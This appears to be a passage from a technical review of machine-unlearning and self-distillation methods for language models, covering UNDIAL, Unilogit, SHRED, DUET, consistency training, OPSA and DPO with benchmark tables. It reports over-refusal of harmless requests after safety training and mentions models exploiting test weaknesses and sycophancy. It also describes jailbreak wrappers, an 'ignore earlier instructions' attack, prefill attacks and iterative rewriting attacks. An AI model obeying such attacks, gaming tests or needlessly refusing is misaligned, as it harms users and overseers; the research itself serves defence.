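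ELM may leave some of the targeted knowledge behind because its adapters don't change the embeddings, the vectors that represent each token when it enters the model. In *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) found that embeddings hold part of a model's knowledge about a concept, and that RMU and other methods removed more of it when the embeddings were edited too. They didn't test ELM.

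## Lowering chosen tokens in the model's own predictions

ELM combines three frozen predictions for every token. UNDIAL, the method by Dong and colleagues, needs only one, because the forget text already shows which token to make less likely. The frozen model reads a passage from the forget text and outputs its logits at each position. UNDIAL then subtracts a fixed amount γ from the logit of the token that comes next in the passage, here called the memorized token:

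new logit = old logit − γ

The other logits stay the same. Softmax turns the result into the target probabilities, and the student learns to match them. If γ is large enough, the model's second most likely token becomes the most likely. The frozen model never changes, so the target is fixed and training has an end point. Gradient ascent, an older method, reverses ordinary training and keeps making the forget text less likely for as long as it runs.

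### Why a fixed subtraction misses strongly memorized text

Subtracting γ from a token's logit divides its odds by exp(γ), which is about 148 at γ = 5. A token with a probability of 90 percent has odds of 9 to 1, so dividing by 148 lowers its odds to 0.061 and its probability to about 6 percent. A token at 99.9999 percent has odds of 999,999 to 1, which fall only to about 6,700 to 1, leaving a target probability of about 99.98 percent. A student that matched this target perfectly would still recite the passage.

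Bringing the second token below 50 percent takes a γ of at least 13.8, compared with 2.2 for the first. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang, 2026) works directly with this gap, measuring how far the memorized token's logit lies above the combined logits of its most likely alternatives. The method trains until the gap is small at a chosen share of positions. If this brings at least 90 tokens in a 100-token passage to a probability of 50 percent or less, the chance of reproducing the whole passage exactly is below one in a billion billion billion. This limit doesn't apply to paraphrases. The method also trains on retain text.

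A larger γ is the simpler remedy, but it has a drawback. Dong and colleagues tested UNDIAL on passages that the GPT-Neo models are known to have memorized. In the table, overlap is the share of three-token sequences in the model's continuations that also occur in the original passage. MAUVE measures how closely generated text resembles human writing, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| GPT-Neo, 125 million parameters | Overlap | MAUVE | Perplexity |
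|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.202 | 0.718 | 17.2 |
| γ = 3 | 0.111 | 0.674 | 32.6 |
| γ = 10 | 0.019 | 0.450 | 65.6 |
| γ = 30 | 0.013 | 0.437 | 64.6 |

Raising γ from 10 to 30 changes little, probably because γ = 10 already removes almost all the probability from most memorized tokens. The damage shows up mainly in free writing. Average accuracy on six language-understanding tests fell only from 50.3 to 49.8 percent at γ = 30.

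A larger model with 2.7 billion parameters lost much less quality. At γ = 10, its overlap fell from 0.389 to 0.089 and its MAUVE score only from 0.800 to 0.774. But given the true passage up to some point, its most likely next token was still the memorized one 77 percent of the time, down from 97 percent. The model had probably assigned some of these tokens such high probability that γ = 10 couldn't displace them. The student may also not have fully matched its targets, and the published figures don't separate these explanations.

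### Setting every memorized token to the same level

Unilogit, the method by Vasilev and colleagues, replaces the fixed subtraction with a fixed result. It gives the memorized token a probability of 1/V, where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The logit that achieves this is

new logit = log [ sum of exp(logit of j) over all other tokens j / (V − 1) ]

In the earlier example with logits 2, 1 and 0, the first token's new logit is about 0.62. Its probability falls from 67 percent to exactly one third, and the other two tokens rise to about 49 and 18 percent. With a vocabulary of 32,000, the memorized token ends at about 0.003 percent, whether it started at 90 percent or 99.9999 percent. Vasilev and colleagues chose 1/V because an untrained model gives every token roughly that probability.

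Unilogit also computes its targets from the current student instead of the frozen model. The ideal teacher would be a model retrained without the forget text. If the forget text is a small part of a larger set of similar training data, the original model should already be close to this retrained model, and successful removal should bring the student even closer. Targets computed from the student should then improve during training.

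Vasilev and colleagues checked this on 100 passages for which they had a retrained model. Unilogit's targets moved toward the retrained model's predictions during training, while UNDIAL's targets were further from those predictions than the original model's unedited predictions were, and got closer only as γ approached zero. In a separate comparison, setting the probability to 1/V worked better than subtracting γ even when both methods used the frozen model, and computing targets from the current student instead helped further. Using the current student has a drawback, though, because once the memorized token's probability reaches 1/V, the student already matches its target and the forget loss does nothing to restore the original proportions among the other tokens.

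The main test was MUSE-News, a benchmark that measures whether a model can forget some BBC articles while remembering others. The scores measure word overlap with the correct text or answer. All three removal methods, including Negative Preference Optimization (NPO), also trained the model on text it was meant to remember.

| Llama 2 7B | Reciting the forget text | Questions on the forget text | Questions on articles to keep |
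|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.6 | 63.3 | 55.0 |
| Retrained without the forget text | 20.3 | 33.9 | 52.3 |
| NPO | 40.7 | 59.4 | 50.6 |
| UNDIAL, γ = 8 | 40.8 | 56.0 | 48.6 |
| Unilogit | 39.4 | 52.4 | 50.9 |

Unilogit did best among methods that retained a similar amount of knowledge, but on questions about the forgotten articles it closed only a little over a third of the gap between the original model and the retrained one. On a test for distinguishing training passages from unseen ones, where a score of 0 matches the retrained model, the original and Unilogit models both scored −99.8. Unilogit had therefore hidden almost none of the evidence that the model had trained on these articles.

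The results were stronger on RWKU, a benchmark about famous people, where the methods trained without retain text. Unilogit lowered the score on the people to forget from 68.4 to 20.4 and the score on related knowledge from 77.5 to 65.7. NPO lowered the forget score about as much, to 19.3, but reduced the related-knowledge score further, to 60.0. UNDIAL's lowest forget score was 56.9.

Vasilev and colleagues, who work at eBay, also tested the methods on eBay listings, this time with retain text. For a seller with 387 listings, Unilogit cut the overlap between the model's completions and the real descriptions from 89.3 to 0.2, while the score for similar listings fell only from 80.8 to 78.2. In another Unilogit run for the same seller, the score for similar listings fell to 25.8. The method has no γ to choose, but the learning rate must still be chosen carefully.

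Vasilev and colleagues acknowledge that Unilogit treats all tokens alike. In "born on June 9", it makes "on" as unlikely as "June", although a model that had never seen the sentence would still predict "on".

### Choosing which tokens to lower

Dong and colleagues tried a version of UNDIAL that computes the loss only at nouns and names, which they found with a standard grammar parser. This version kept more of the model's writing ability at the same level of forgetting. *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) also concentrates on facts, but does so by changing the frozen model's attention so that each token attends more evenly to the tokens before it. This lowers the probability of factual tokens more than that of function words, so the smoothed model's predictions can serve as targets. The method still needs a retain loss.

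Hu, Rostami and colleagues (2026), in *SHRED*, use the model's own probabilities to choose the positions. Their procedure has four stages:

1. The frozen model reads the forget text and assigns a probability to each token. SHRED skips the opening tokens, or the question in a question-and-answer pair, because low probabilities there may only reflect a lack of context.
2. SHRED ranks the remaining positions and selects the least probable ones, by default half of them.
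3. At the selected positions, it removes the memorized token from the frozen prediction and rescales the rest. At the other positions, the target is the frozen prediction without any edits.
4. The student learns to match these targets at all the positions from stage 2.

To find memorized facts, SHRED selects the least probable tokens in a passage, because a name or date is usually harder to predict than the grammar around it, even when the passage is memorized. Suppose the frozen model gives "was", "born" and "on" probabilities above 99 percent, and "June", "9" and "1951" about 95 percent each. The three parts of the date rank lowest, so SHRED removes them from the model's predictions and leaves its predictions for the other words unchanged. If "August" had 1 percent where "June" had 95, removing "June" raises "August" to 20 percent.

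A second version, meant to catch paraphrases, removes the memorized token along with the smallest set of likely tokens that together hold at least 90 percent of the probability. If the memorized token alone has 95 percent, the set contains only that token, so the two versions differ only where the model is less certain.

To save memory, SHRED compares the student with the target only on the most likely tokens left after the removal. Taken literally, the published formula would give the student nothing to learn, because the student starts as a copy of the frozen model and already matches the target on those tokens. A working version has to include the removed tokens in the comparison.

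The untouched positions help preserve the student's general language ability, as retain text does in other methods. If the student starts to lose grammar or common phrases, its predictions at these positions move away from the frozen model's, and the loss rises. Hu and colleagues varied the share of selected positions on TOFU, a benchmark of questions and answers about invented authors. The model forgot little when 10 percent of positions were selected, and its general performance suffered most when all were selected. Selecting 50 to 75 percent gave the best results. When they trained a small LoRA adapter instead of all the weights, the model forgot just as much, but its general performance was about 8 points lower.

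### SHRED's results

Hu and colleagues compared SHRED with gradient ascent and NPO, which also had retain text. In the table, the first number in each pair measures recall of the forget text (lower is better), and the second measures knowledge or general ability that should remain (higher is better). The benchmarks use different measures, so only numbers in the same row are comparable. Hubble uses models trained from scratch on known texts, some about individual people or things and some from literature.

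| Benchmark | Original | Retrained | Gradient ascent | NPO | SHRED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU | | | 0.181 / 0.454 | 0.294 / 0.557 | 0.055 / 0.637 |
| MUSE-News | 0.584 / 0.552 | 0.208 / 0.550 | | | 0.202 / 0.389 |
| MUSE-Books | 0.594 / 0.669 | 0.289 / 0.745 | 0.030 / 0.196 | 0.250 / 0.446 | 0.237 / 0.519 |
| RWKU | 0.801 / 0.635 | | 0.081 / 0.245 | 0.506 / 0.605 | 0.277 / 0.565 |
| Hubble, facts | 1.000 / 0.501 | 0.119 / 0.515 | 0.394 / 0.503 | 0.964 / 0.503 | 0.113 / 0.512 |
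| Hubble, literature | 0.197 / 0.501 | 0.169 / 0.515 | 0.176 / 0.505 | 0.184 / 0.502 | 0.176 / 0.505 |

SHRED does best on the Hubble facts, where it nearly matches the retrained model, while NPO removes almost nothing. It ties with gradient ascent on the Hubble literature, but the original model recited little of that text.

On MUSE-News, a model trained with SHRED reproduces the forget text no more than the retrained model does. It also scores −12.2 on the test for recognizing training passages, much closer to the ideal of 0 than Unilogit's −99.8. But it scores only 0.389 on knowledge of the articles it should have kept, compared with 0.550 for the retrained model. On MUSE-Books, which uses the Harry Potter series as forget text, the corresponding scores are 0.519 and 0.745. This is probably because the untouched positions all come from the forget text, so they preserve its grammar and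 ordinary phrasing but include no facts from other articles or books.

The overall TOFU score doesn't show a similar loss. After SHRED, the model scored 0.74 on the invented authors it should have remembered, compared with 0.99 for the retrained model. Gains on real authors and world facts offset this loss. The original model had lost some of that knowledge when it learned about the invented authors. After SHRED, for example, it again named Khushwant Singh as the author of *Train to Pakistan*.

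Cross-Entropy Unlearning, which used retain text, beat SHRED on both RWKU measures, scoring 0.265 and 0.582. However, it scored zero on both MUSE-Books measures, so it destroyed the knowledge it should have kept there.

Hu and colleagues also show the models' answers about a forgotten person, an invented author named Rajeev Majumdar whose birth date is June 9, 1951. The retrained model guessed August 12, 1971, and the SHRED model answered March 25, 1951. The researchers count the SHRED model's answer as successful forgetting, although the year is still correct.

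SHRED hardly worked on the cybersecurity questions in WMDP, where accuracy fell only 3 to 5 points. Hu and colleagues searched the forget text that comes with the benchmark for long words from the correct answers, and found a match for 46 percent of the questions. They read five of the matches, and in four the text used the word in an unrelated way, such as "address" in a passage about network hardware. They estimate that the text contains the answers to only 10 to 15 percent of the questions. Five matches are too few for a reliable estimate, but the examples show why SHRED can't remove knowledge that its forget text doesn't contain.

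### Letting the model write the forget text

A model that has learned a subject may be able to write the missing text. The instruction search by Xie and colleagues, which produced the toxic forget text mentioned earlier, scores each instruction by how relevant and varied the model's responses are. The variety score is higher when the new responses differ in meaning from each other and from those already collected. A small neural network learns which instructions score well and picks the next one to try. The highest-scoring instructions for toxic language were simple requests for a toxic and insulting response.

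Xie and colleagues train a LoRA adapter on this text and subtract the adapter's weights from the model, rather than building targets from the text. To isolate the effect of the text, they adjusted the size of the subtraction until self-written and outside text removed about the same amount of toxicity. Perplexity then rose from 7.2 to 7.8 with the self-written text and to 10.4 with the outside text. They also deliberately made the model worse at finding people's names in a passage. When self-written and outside examples had reduced this ability equally, the model's average score on other kinds of names and terms was 0.28 with the self-written examples and 0.23 with the outside ones.

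The full method, which alternates between subtracting forget adapters and adding retain adapters, can also remove a skill. Xie and colleagues had Llama 3 write 1,009 solutions to programming problems and used them to remove its coding ability. The share of test problems it solved fell from 69.3 to 0.3 percent, while its accuracy on math problems fell from 74.4 to 65.1 percent. The programming problems and the tests for checking solutions came from an existing benchmark.

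*LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* starts from just the name of a subject. A language model lists ten subfields and writes 20 bullet points on each subfield for each of four education levels, from elementary school to PhD. It expands each of the 800 points into five textbook chapters, and the 20,000 longest sentences become the forget text. The intermediate steps made the text more varied, and for biosecurity and Harry Potter they also improved the balance between forgetting the subject and keeping general ability.

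The next table gives the biosecurity figures for the earlier comparison of forget text written by GPT-4o-mini, Mistral and Llama 3. The removal method was Representation Rerouting, which changes a model's internal activations on the forget text and uses Wikipedia articles as retain text.

| Author of the forget text | Mistral, biosecurity | Mistral, MMLU | Llama 3, biosecurity | Llama 3, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
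| No removal | 67.5% | 59.6% | 71.0% | 63.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 31.8% | 47.7% | 37.7% | 58.1% |
| Mistral | 27.2% | 57.8% | 44.7% | 62.1% |
| Llama 3 | 49.4% | 59.4% | 53.1% | 63.5% |

Mistral's own text also did less damage to the model's general knowledge than GPT-4o-mini's text did. Llama 3's text removed the least from both models, so the text itself seems to be the problem. Llama 3 could write effective text about Harry Potter, however. Its chapters lowered its own accuracy on questions about the series from 75.6 to 25.2 percent, about as low as GPT-4o-mini's text did.

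These results may not carry over to UNDIAL, Unilogit or SHRED. The sample sentences from GPT-4o-mini's biosecurity textbook discuss the ethics of working with local communities and the place of tea in Asian cultures. Such text can still help a method that disrupts a model's activations across a whole subject, but lowering the probability of its tokens would do little to make the model forget how a pathogen spreads.

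The closest evidence for training on edited predictions comes from ELM. When ELM was applied to Mistral using a Harry Potter textbook written by GPT-4o-mini, accuracy on questions about the series fell from 71.7 to 36.0 percent. Using excerpts from the novels lowered it only to 53.9 percent. The effects of ELM's contrast between expert and novice may spread to related facts more easily than the effects of removing individual tokens.

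Self-written text also leaves out anything the model doesn't produce when asked. GPT-Neo recites many memorized passages when given the words that come before them, but a general request for memorized text is unlikely to produce a particular one. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests may omit the details that most need removing. Errors are another problem for methods that lower individual tokens. If a model writes the wrong phone number for someone, lowering the probability of those digits leaves the memorized number in place. Somebody would have to supply the correct number before UNDIAL or SHRED could remove it.

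## Copying what the model does under a better prompt

Making a memorized token less likely doesn't specify what the model should write instead. If the frozen model already behaves well under another prompt, we can train a student to copy its predictions under that prompt, without subtracting anything from them. The anchor methods for image models do this when they train a student to treat "Grumpy Cat" as "cat".

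Askell and colleagues (2021) introduced this idea for language models in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* and called it context distillation. They gave a model a long prompt of sample conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, then trained it to make the same predictions without the prompt.

### Consistency training

In context distillation, the frozen model's prompt includes helpful text that the student doesn't see. Consistency training instead adds misleading text to the student's prompt only. Irpan and colleagues call the frozen model's input the clean prompt and the student's input the wrapped prompt. To reduce sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users' mistakes, they take a multiple-choice question and add that the user prefers a particular wrong answer. To reduce compliance with harmful requests, they wrap a request that the model refuses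 in a manipulative framing that gets the model to comply.

The output version, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), comes from earlier work by Chua and colleagues. The frozen initial model answers each clean prompt, and the student trains for one pass through the data to give the same answer to the wrapped prompt. The loss is cross-entropy on the tokens of that answer, so the student learns from one sampled answer rather than from the frozen model's full predictions.

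Irpan and colleagues describe BCT as a kind of recontextualization, a method that Azarbal and colleagues proposed in 2025. In recontextualization, the model answers a prompt that encourages good behavior and is then trained to give the same answer to a prompt that asks for bad behavior. For example, a model told not to exploit weaknesses in the tests might write a program that solves the task without exploiting them. It is then trained to write the same program when told to exploit them.

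Activation consistency training (ACT) works on the model's internal state while it reads the prompt, and doesn't train on answers at all. Its loss is

average over t and l of ‖h_student(wrapped prompt) − h_frozen(clean prompt)‖²

where h is the residual stream, the vector that each layer receives and adds to, at token position t and layer l. Before training anything, Irpan and colleagues tested the idea by copying activations from the clean prompt into the model as it read the wrapped one. Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, then avoided the user's wrong answer 86 percent of the time, up from 49 percent. Copying activations at only one layer raised this to 65 percent, which is why ACT matches all of them.

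ACT matches only the token positions in the longest ending that the two prompts share. When Irpan and colleagues tried matching all positions, training became unstable. They don't analyze the cause, but a likely one is that most positions in the two prompts hold different words, so the loss trains the student to process a remark about the user's opinion as if it were part of the question. If the misleading text comes last, the shared ending may be only the marker that closes the prompt. ACT still reduced compliance with harmful requests of this form.

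### Results by model

Irpan and colleagues compared both versions with two baselines. The first trains on good answers from an older model, which they call stale data. The second is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favor one answer over another. For DPO, they used the model's response to the clean prompt as the preferred answer and its response to the wrapped prompt as the rejected one.

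The sycophancy test used MMLU questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. In each cell of the table, the first number is the percentage of questions on which the model avoided the suggested answer, and the second is its accuracy on MMLU without suggestions.

| Model | Original | Stale data | DPO | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 / 61.0 | 61.8 / 52.8 | 72.0 / 60.9 | 64.0 / 58.6 | 61.7 / 61.6 |
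| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 / 76.9 | 70.3 / 77.3 | 71.9 / 77.2 | 82.4 / 77.7 | 80.0 / 78.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 / 65.9 | 64.0 / 65.3 | 66.1 / 65.3 | 73.3 / 66.5 | 74.0 / 66.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 / 81.4 | 73.0 / 79.7 | 72.5 / 82.9 | 80.1 / 83.3 | 79.5 / 82.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 / 90.3 | 81.4 / 66.4 | 73.0 / 89.6 | 86.7 / 87.8 | 89.2 / 89.1 |

ACT and BCT both raised resistance to the user's suggestion by 10 to 12 points on the three middle models without lowering general knowledge. Gemini, a larger commercial model, was already fairly resistant and gained little. DPO worked best on the smallest model but made Gemini more sycophantic. The stale answers came from GPT-3.5-Turbo, a much weaker model, and training on them lowered Gemini's MMLU accuracy by 24 points.

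Of the harmful requests, Irpan and colleagues kept only those the model refused when asked plainly but answered when wrapped, which left between 830 and 1,330 training examples per model. The first number in the next table is the percentage of wrapped harmful requests that the model fulfilled on the ClearHarm benchmark. The second is the percentage it answered from a set of harmless requests chosen to look harmful.

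| Model | Original | Stale data | DPO | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 54.4 / 95.2 | | 2.2 / 88.6 | 16.9 / 93.3 | 2.1 / 92.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.3 / 93.3 | | 1.8 / 88.5 | 13.5 / 95.2 | 3.5 / 90.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 88.8 / 98.1 | 3.9 / 81.9 | 20.8 / 91.4 | 72.4 / 100 | 33.7 / 92.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 / 97.1 | 6.1 / 69.9 | 5.6 / 76.2 | 56.3 / 100 | 11.0 / 89.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.8 / 98.1 | 11.2 / 87.5 | 3.5 / 63.8 | 52.2 / 95.2 | 2.9 / 73.1 |

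BCT nearly eliminated harmful compliance in Gemini, but the model also began refusing about a quarter of the harmless requests. On a second set of harmless requests, the share it answered fell from 89.5 to 77.9 percent. The training examples contained only refusals, and Irpan and colleagues expect that mixing in harmless requests would help. Every model answered fewer requests in the second set after DPO than after BCT. Models answered more after ACT than after BCT, but ACT left much of the harmful compliance in the three newer models. Small differences in these results are weak evidence because each harmless set has only about 100 prompts.

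Fresh answers were less of an advantage here. On Gemma 3 4B, training on stale answers reduced harmful compliance far more than BCT did, and on Gemini it preserved more harmless answers. This time the stale answers came from the previous generation of the same model family, which was much closer in ability. Training on them still left MMLU accuracy 0.5 to 1.6 points lower than BCT did.

ACT and BCT seem to change the model in different ways. In sycophancy training on Gemma 3 4B, BCT pushed the activations for the two prompts further apart, while ACT hardly lowered BCT's loss. Training Gemini with both methods on harmful requests worked about as well as using BCT alone, perhaps because ACT's part of the loss had so little weight.

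### Learning to follow an instruction to forget

A prompt can also tell the frozen model not to use certain knowledge. Zhong, Yang and Zhu (2026), in *DUET*, instructed a model to respond as if it had never known about the Harry Potter books. The frozen model reads each question with this instruction, and the student reads the question alone. For the first token of the answer, the student learns to match the frozen model's K highest logits:

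sum over those K tokens i of L(student's logit for i, frozen model's logit for i)

L is roughly the squared difference when the difference is small and the absolute difference when it is large, so a few extreme values don't dominate. K is usually 1,000.

The training data contained 100 questions about Harry Potter and 100 on other subjects, about 2,200 tokens in all, compared with about 1.44 million in the novels. DUET doesn't need correct answers or written refusals for the questions about what the model should forget, but a language model used the novels to write those questions.

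Zhong and colleagues tested Llama 3.2 3B on another 500 Harry Potter questions. The first two columns show word overlap with the correct answers, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Version | Harry Potter questions | Other questions | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40.0 | 84.3 | 61.5% |
| Original with the instruction | 4.5 | 80.1 | 61.5% |
| DUET | 6.0 | 78.3 | 61.5% |
| DUET without the other questions | 4.5 | 69.3 | 55.2% |
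| Negative Preference Optimization with retain text | 33.6 | 80.3 | 59.5% |
| Training on written refusals | 37.8 | 75.3 | 60.5% |

The DUET student came close to the instructed model on all three measures without the instruction in its prompt. When a user told the instructed model to ignore earlier instructions, its Harry Potter score rose from 4.5 to 37.6. The same request raised the student's score only from 6.0 to 7.3.

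DUET reduced Zephyr-7B's accuracy on dangerous knowledge to 29.4 percent in biosecurity and 26.6 percent in cybersecurity, about the same as ELM. DUET used only 200 questions on each subject. MMLU accuracy rose slightly, from 58.1 to about 60.6 percent.

The instruction's wording matters greatly. Telling the frozen model to refuse every question left the student with a Harry Potter score of 25.6 and cut its score on other questions to 50.5. An irrelevant instruction to shorten answers left the Harry Potter score at 27.6. Combining predictions from three differently worded instructions also worked less well than using one, possibly because the predictions' most likely tokens conflicted.

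Zhong and colleagues attribute DUET's success to the extra information in the frozen model's full prediction. Training on only the first token of a written refusal left the Harry Potter score at 34.7, which supports their explanation, but DUET lowered the score to 5.7 by matching a single logit (K = 1). The additional logits therefore seem to matter mainly for preserving other knowledge, where the score rose from 63.2 at K = 1 to 76.3 at K = 1,000. At K = 5,000, the student forgot a little less.

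A low score doesn't show that the knowledge is gone, because the student learned to decline, as the instructed model does. Its most likely first words became ones such as "Unfortunately". The forgetting carried over from answering questions to continuing passages. The student's score on Harry Potter passages fell from 26.5 to 7.1, but its score on unrelated passages also fell, from 65.8 to 55.3. A version trained to continue passages forgot more and kept its score on unrelated passages.

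### Letting the student write the text

BCT trains on answers that the initial model wrote, and DUET trains only on the start of an answer. Once the student writes its own text, an early mistake can lead it into passages that neither method covered. On-policy self-distillation trains on the student's own answers instead. The student answers a question x, and a copy of the model with a better prompt reads that answer and predicts each next token. The loss is

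sum over positions t of KL(prompted copy's prediction ‖ student's prediction)

where both models see the same x and the same tokens before t. ESD does something similar when it trains on latents from the student's own partial runs.

Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, used this method to teach skills and facts. Their better prompt includes an expert's answer to the question, so the method needs outside demonstrations. On a task of choosing the right software tool, the original model solved 42 percent of the examples without a demonstration and all of them with one. Training on the student's own answers worked better than training on the prompted copy's answers. In a test on events from 2025, the student answered 89 percent of questions fully correctly, compared with 80 percent for a model trained with ordinary fine-tuning.

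In these experiments, the prompted copy's weights were a running average of the student's, as in SDD, rather than strictly frozen. A frozen copy made training stable but gave weaker results because it didn't improve along with the student. Using the current student instead made training unstable. A frozen copy may be less of a handicap for removing a behavior, since the aim is to reproduce something the original model already does. The method took about 2.5 times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning and four times as long.

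Changing the model's activations can replace the better prompt. Lu, Chaudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation*, sampled four solutions to each of 512 math problems and separated those that reached a correct answer within a length limit from the rest. The difference between the two groups' average activations gives a direction d. At every token, the frozen copy shifts its internal state h along this direction:

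new h = h + α‖h‖d

where α sets the size of the shift. The student then learns from the shifted copy's predictions on its own solutions. For one 8-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on four math competitions rose from 67.6 to 71.9 percent, compared with 69.0 percent when the frozen copy saw a reference solution instead. When Lu and colleagues reversed the direction or used a random one, accuracy fell as training continued.

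The shift also keeps its effect in long answers. In the first 2,000 tokens, training with a reference solution changed the student's logits about as strongly as training with the shift. Beyond 16,000 tokens, training with a reference solution had only about two thirds as much effect as training with the shift.

Neither paper tested whether the method can suppress a behavior. Lu and colleagues describe another method, SafeSteer, which builds a direction from harmful and harmless instructions and uses it to obtain a copy of the model that refuses. It then trains the student only on selected safety-related tokens.

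### Testing it on harmful answers

*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests suppression with a strictly frozen copy of the model. Its method, OPSA, gives the copy a prompt that encourages refusal for harmful requests and another that encourages helpfulness for harmless ones. The model being trained gets neither prompt. OPSA uses existing requests labeled harmful or harmless, but no written answers.

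The table compares OPSA with ThinkSafe, which has the model write safe answers under a refusal prompt, filters them with a safety classifier and then trains the model on that fixed set of answers. The figures for harmful answers and refusals are percentages averaged over several benchmarks, and the last column is average accuracy on math, science and programming problems.

| Model | Harmful answers: original / ThinkSafe / OPSA | Harmless requests refused: ThinkSafe / OPSA | Reasoning: original / ThinkSafe / OPSA |
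|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 65.9 / 19.0 / 15.4 | 14.8 / 6.4 | 51.7 / 44.3 / 48.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 49.2 / 13.8 / 3.9 | 4.6 / 11.9 | 71.4 / 67.8 / 72.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 27.3 / 1.1 / 1.9 | 8.1 / 6.2 | 84.0 / 83.3 / 86.6 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 73.3 / 42.0 / 32.3 | 13.9 / 6.3 | 61.2 / 57.6 / 60.9 |
| R1-Distill-8B | 54.8 / 10.0 / 8.8 | 8.0 / 4.1 | 73.0 / 71.1 / 71.8 |

OPSA preserved reasoning better on all five models and left fewer harmful answers on four. The original models refused fewer than 2 percent of the harmless requests, so both methods made them more cautious than necessary.

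Fu and colleagues credit the improvement to training on the student's own text, but OPSA differs from ThinkSafe in other ways too. ThinkSafe trains on one chosen token at each position, while OPSA matches the frozen copy's full prediction. OPSA also gives the frozen copy a prompt that discourages needless refusals. Either difference could explain part of the result.

The refusal prompt changes the frozen copy's predictions mostly within the first ten tokens of an answer, where the model starts to comply or refuse. OPSA was therefore strongest against attacks that supply the opening words of a harmful answer, none of which succeeded against the two larger Qwen3 models. It did less well when another model kept rewriting the request in response to refusals. These attacks succeeded 12.8 percent of the time against Qwen3-8B with OPSA and 8.6 percent with ThinkSafe, compared with 29.8 percent for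 the original model.

Several other methods follow the same plan. *PolicyAlign* (2026) gives the copy a written safety policy. *CUSE* (2026) removes knowledge from models that handle both images and text, using one prompt for what the model should forget and another for what it should keep. *EOPSA* (2026) finds that when the prompted copy scores the student's own text, it stops providing useful corrections once the student is well into an unsafe answer.

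### The student depends on what the prompt can achieve

The frozen model has to behave well under some prompt for the student to learn anything useful from it. Irpan and colleagues warn that consistency training could otherwise make a model consistently unsafe, so they removed harmful requests that the model already answered when asked plainly. Similarly, if the frozen model answers a factual question wrongly when the user suggests no answer, BCT teaches the student to keep giving that wrong answer whatever the user suggests.

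Fu and colleagues measure how much a prompt can contribute before they train on it. Their flip rate is the share of harmful requests that the frozen model answers unsafely without the prompt and safely with it. They used this rate to choose the best of 30 candidate prompts. They also tested three prompts on each of three models, with flip rates ranging from 9 to 78 percent. Prompts with higher rates always produced students that gave fewer harmful answers. The test covered only nine training runs, but measuring the flip rate requires no training, so it is an easy way to reject a weak prompt.

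Smaller models may not follow the better prompt well enough. When Shenfeld and colleagues taught science questions to models of different sizes, their method scored lower than ordinary fine-tuning at 3 billion parameters, but four points higher at 7 billion and seven points higher at 14 billion. They also struggled to turn a model that answers directly into one that writes out its reasoning first.

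If no prompt works well enough, developers can train the copy before using it. *LEAF-OPD* (2026), which removes knowledge, briefly fine-tunes copies that give weak guidance. *Constitutional On-Policy Safe Distillation* (2026) also adjusts its copy first, to reduce the conflict between safety and expressive writing. But the targets then no longer come from the original model alone, and the extra training needs its own examples.

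The student also learns side effects of the prompt. Shenfeld and colleagues' students sometimes began answers with "Based on the text...", although they had received no text. Leaving the first few tokens out of the loss mostly fixed this. That remedy would be awkward for OPSA, whose most important corrections fall on those tokens. (Less visible traits can carry over as well, which matters for why removed behavior can return.)

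Students copy more serious mistakes too. Zhong, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *Harmonizing Multi-Objective LLM Unlearning via Unified Domain Representation and Bidirectional Logit Distillation*, gave a frozen model one long prompt with instructions to forget Harry Potter, keep answering questions on related subjects and resist attacks. The instructions interfered with each other, and accuracy on related subjects fell from 57.3 to 26.8 percent. A DUET student trained on this model's predictions also scored 26.8 percent. Attacks that supply the start of an answer succeeded 39.5 percent of the time against the student, compared with 13.5 percent against the instructed model. DUET trains only the first token, so it may have had little effect on what follows an opening that an attacker supplies.

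Giving the frozen model a separate prompt for each purpose restored its accuracy on related subjects to 58.5 percent. The new method trains on such prompts, and its student also scored 58.5 percent, while attacks succeeded 12.5 percent of the time. The method's loss has an extra term that lowers the probability of the student's most likely tokens when the instructed model doesn't favor them. Switching back to DUET's loss but keeping the new prompts and training data reduced accuracy on related subjects only to 57.6 percent and left the attack rate unchanged, so most of the improvement came from the prompts and data.

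## Preference training against the model's own outputs

A student that copies a prompted model learns only from good answers. Preference training also uses bad ones, which are usually easy to get because the model already produces them. The most common method, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. It uses the frozen model to measure how far the student has moved, rather than as a target to match. Irpan and colleagues used DPO as a baseline for consistency training.

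### How DPO uses the frozen model

DPO assumes that every answer y has a reward R(y), an unknown score for how good it is. The student should earn a high average reward without moving far from the frozen model:

maximize: average R(y) − β KL(student ‖ frozen model)

A larger β keeps the student closer. This problem has an exact solution, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) calls the method's key idea:

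p_new(y) = p_frozen(y) exp[R(y)/β] / Z

Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Computing it would mean adding up terms for every possible answer, which is impractical. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) gets around this by solving for the reward:

R(y) = β log [p_new(y) / p_frozen(y)] + β log Z

A standard model of human choices says that a judge prefers answer y₊ to answer y₋ with probability σ(R(y₊) − R(y₋)), where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + exp(−u)). Both answers belong to the same prompt, so they share the same Z, and the subtraction cancels it. Let r be the student's probability for an answer divided by the frozen model's. The loss is then

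−log σ(β log r₊ − β log r₋)

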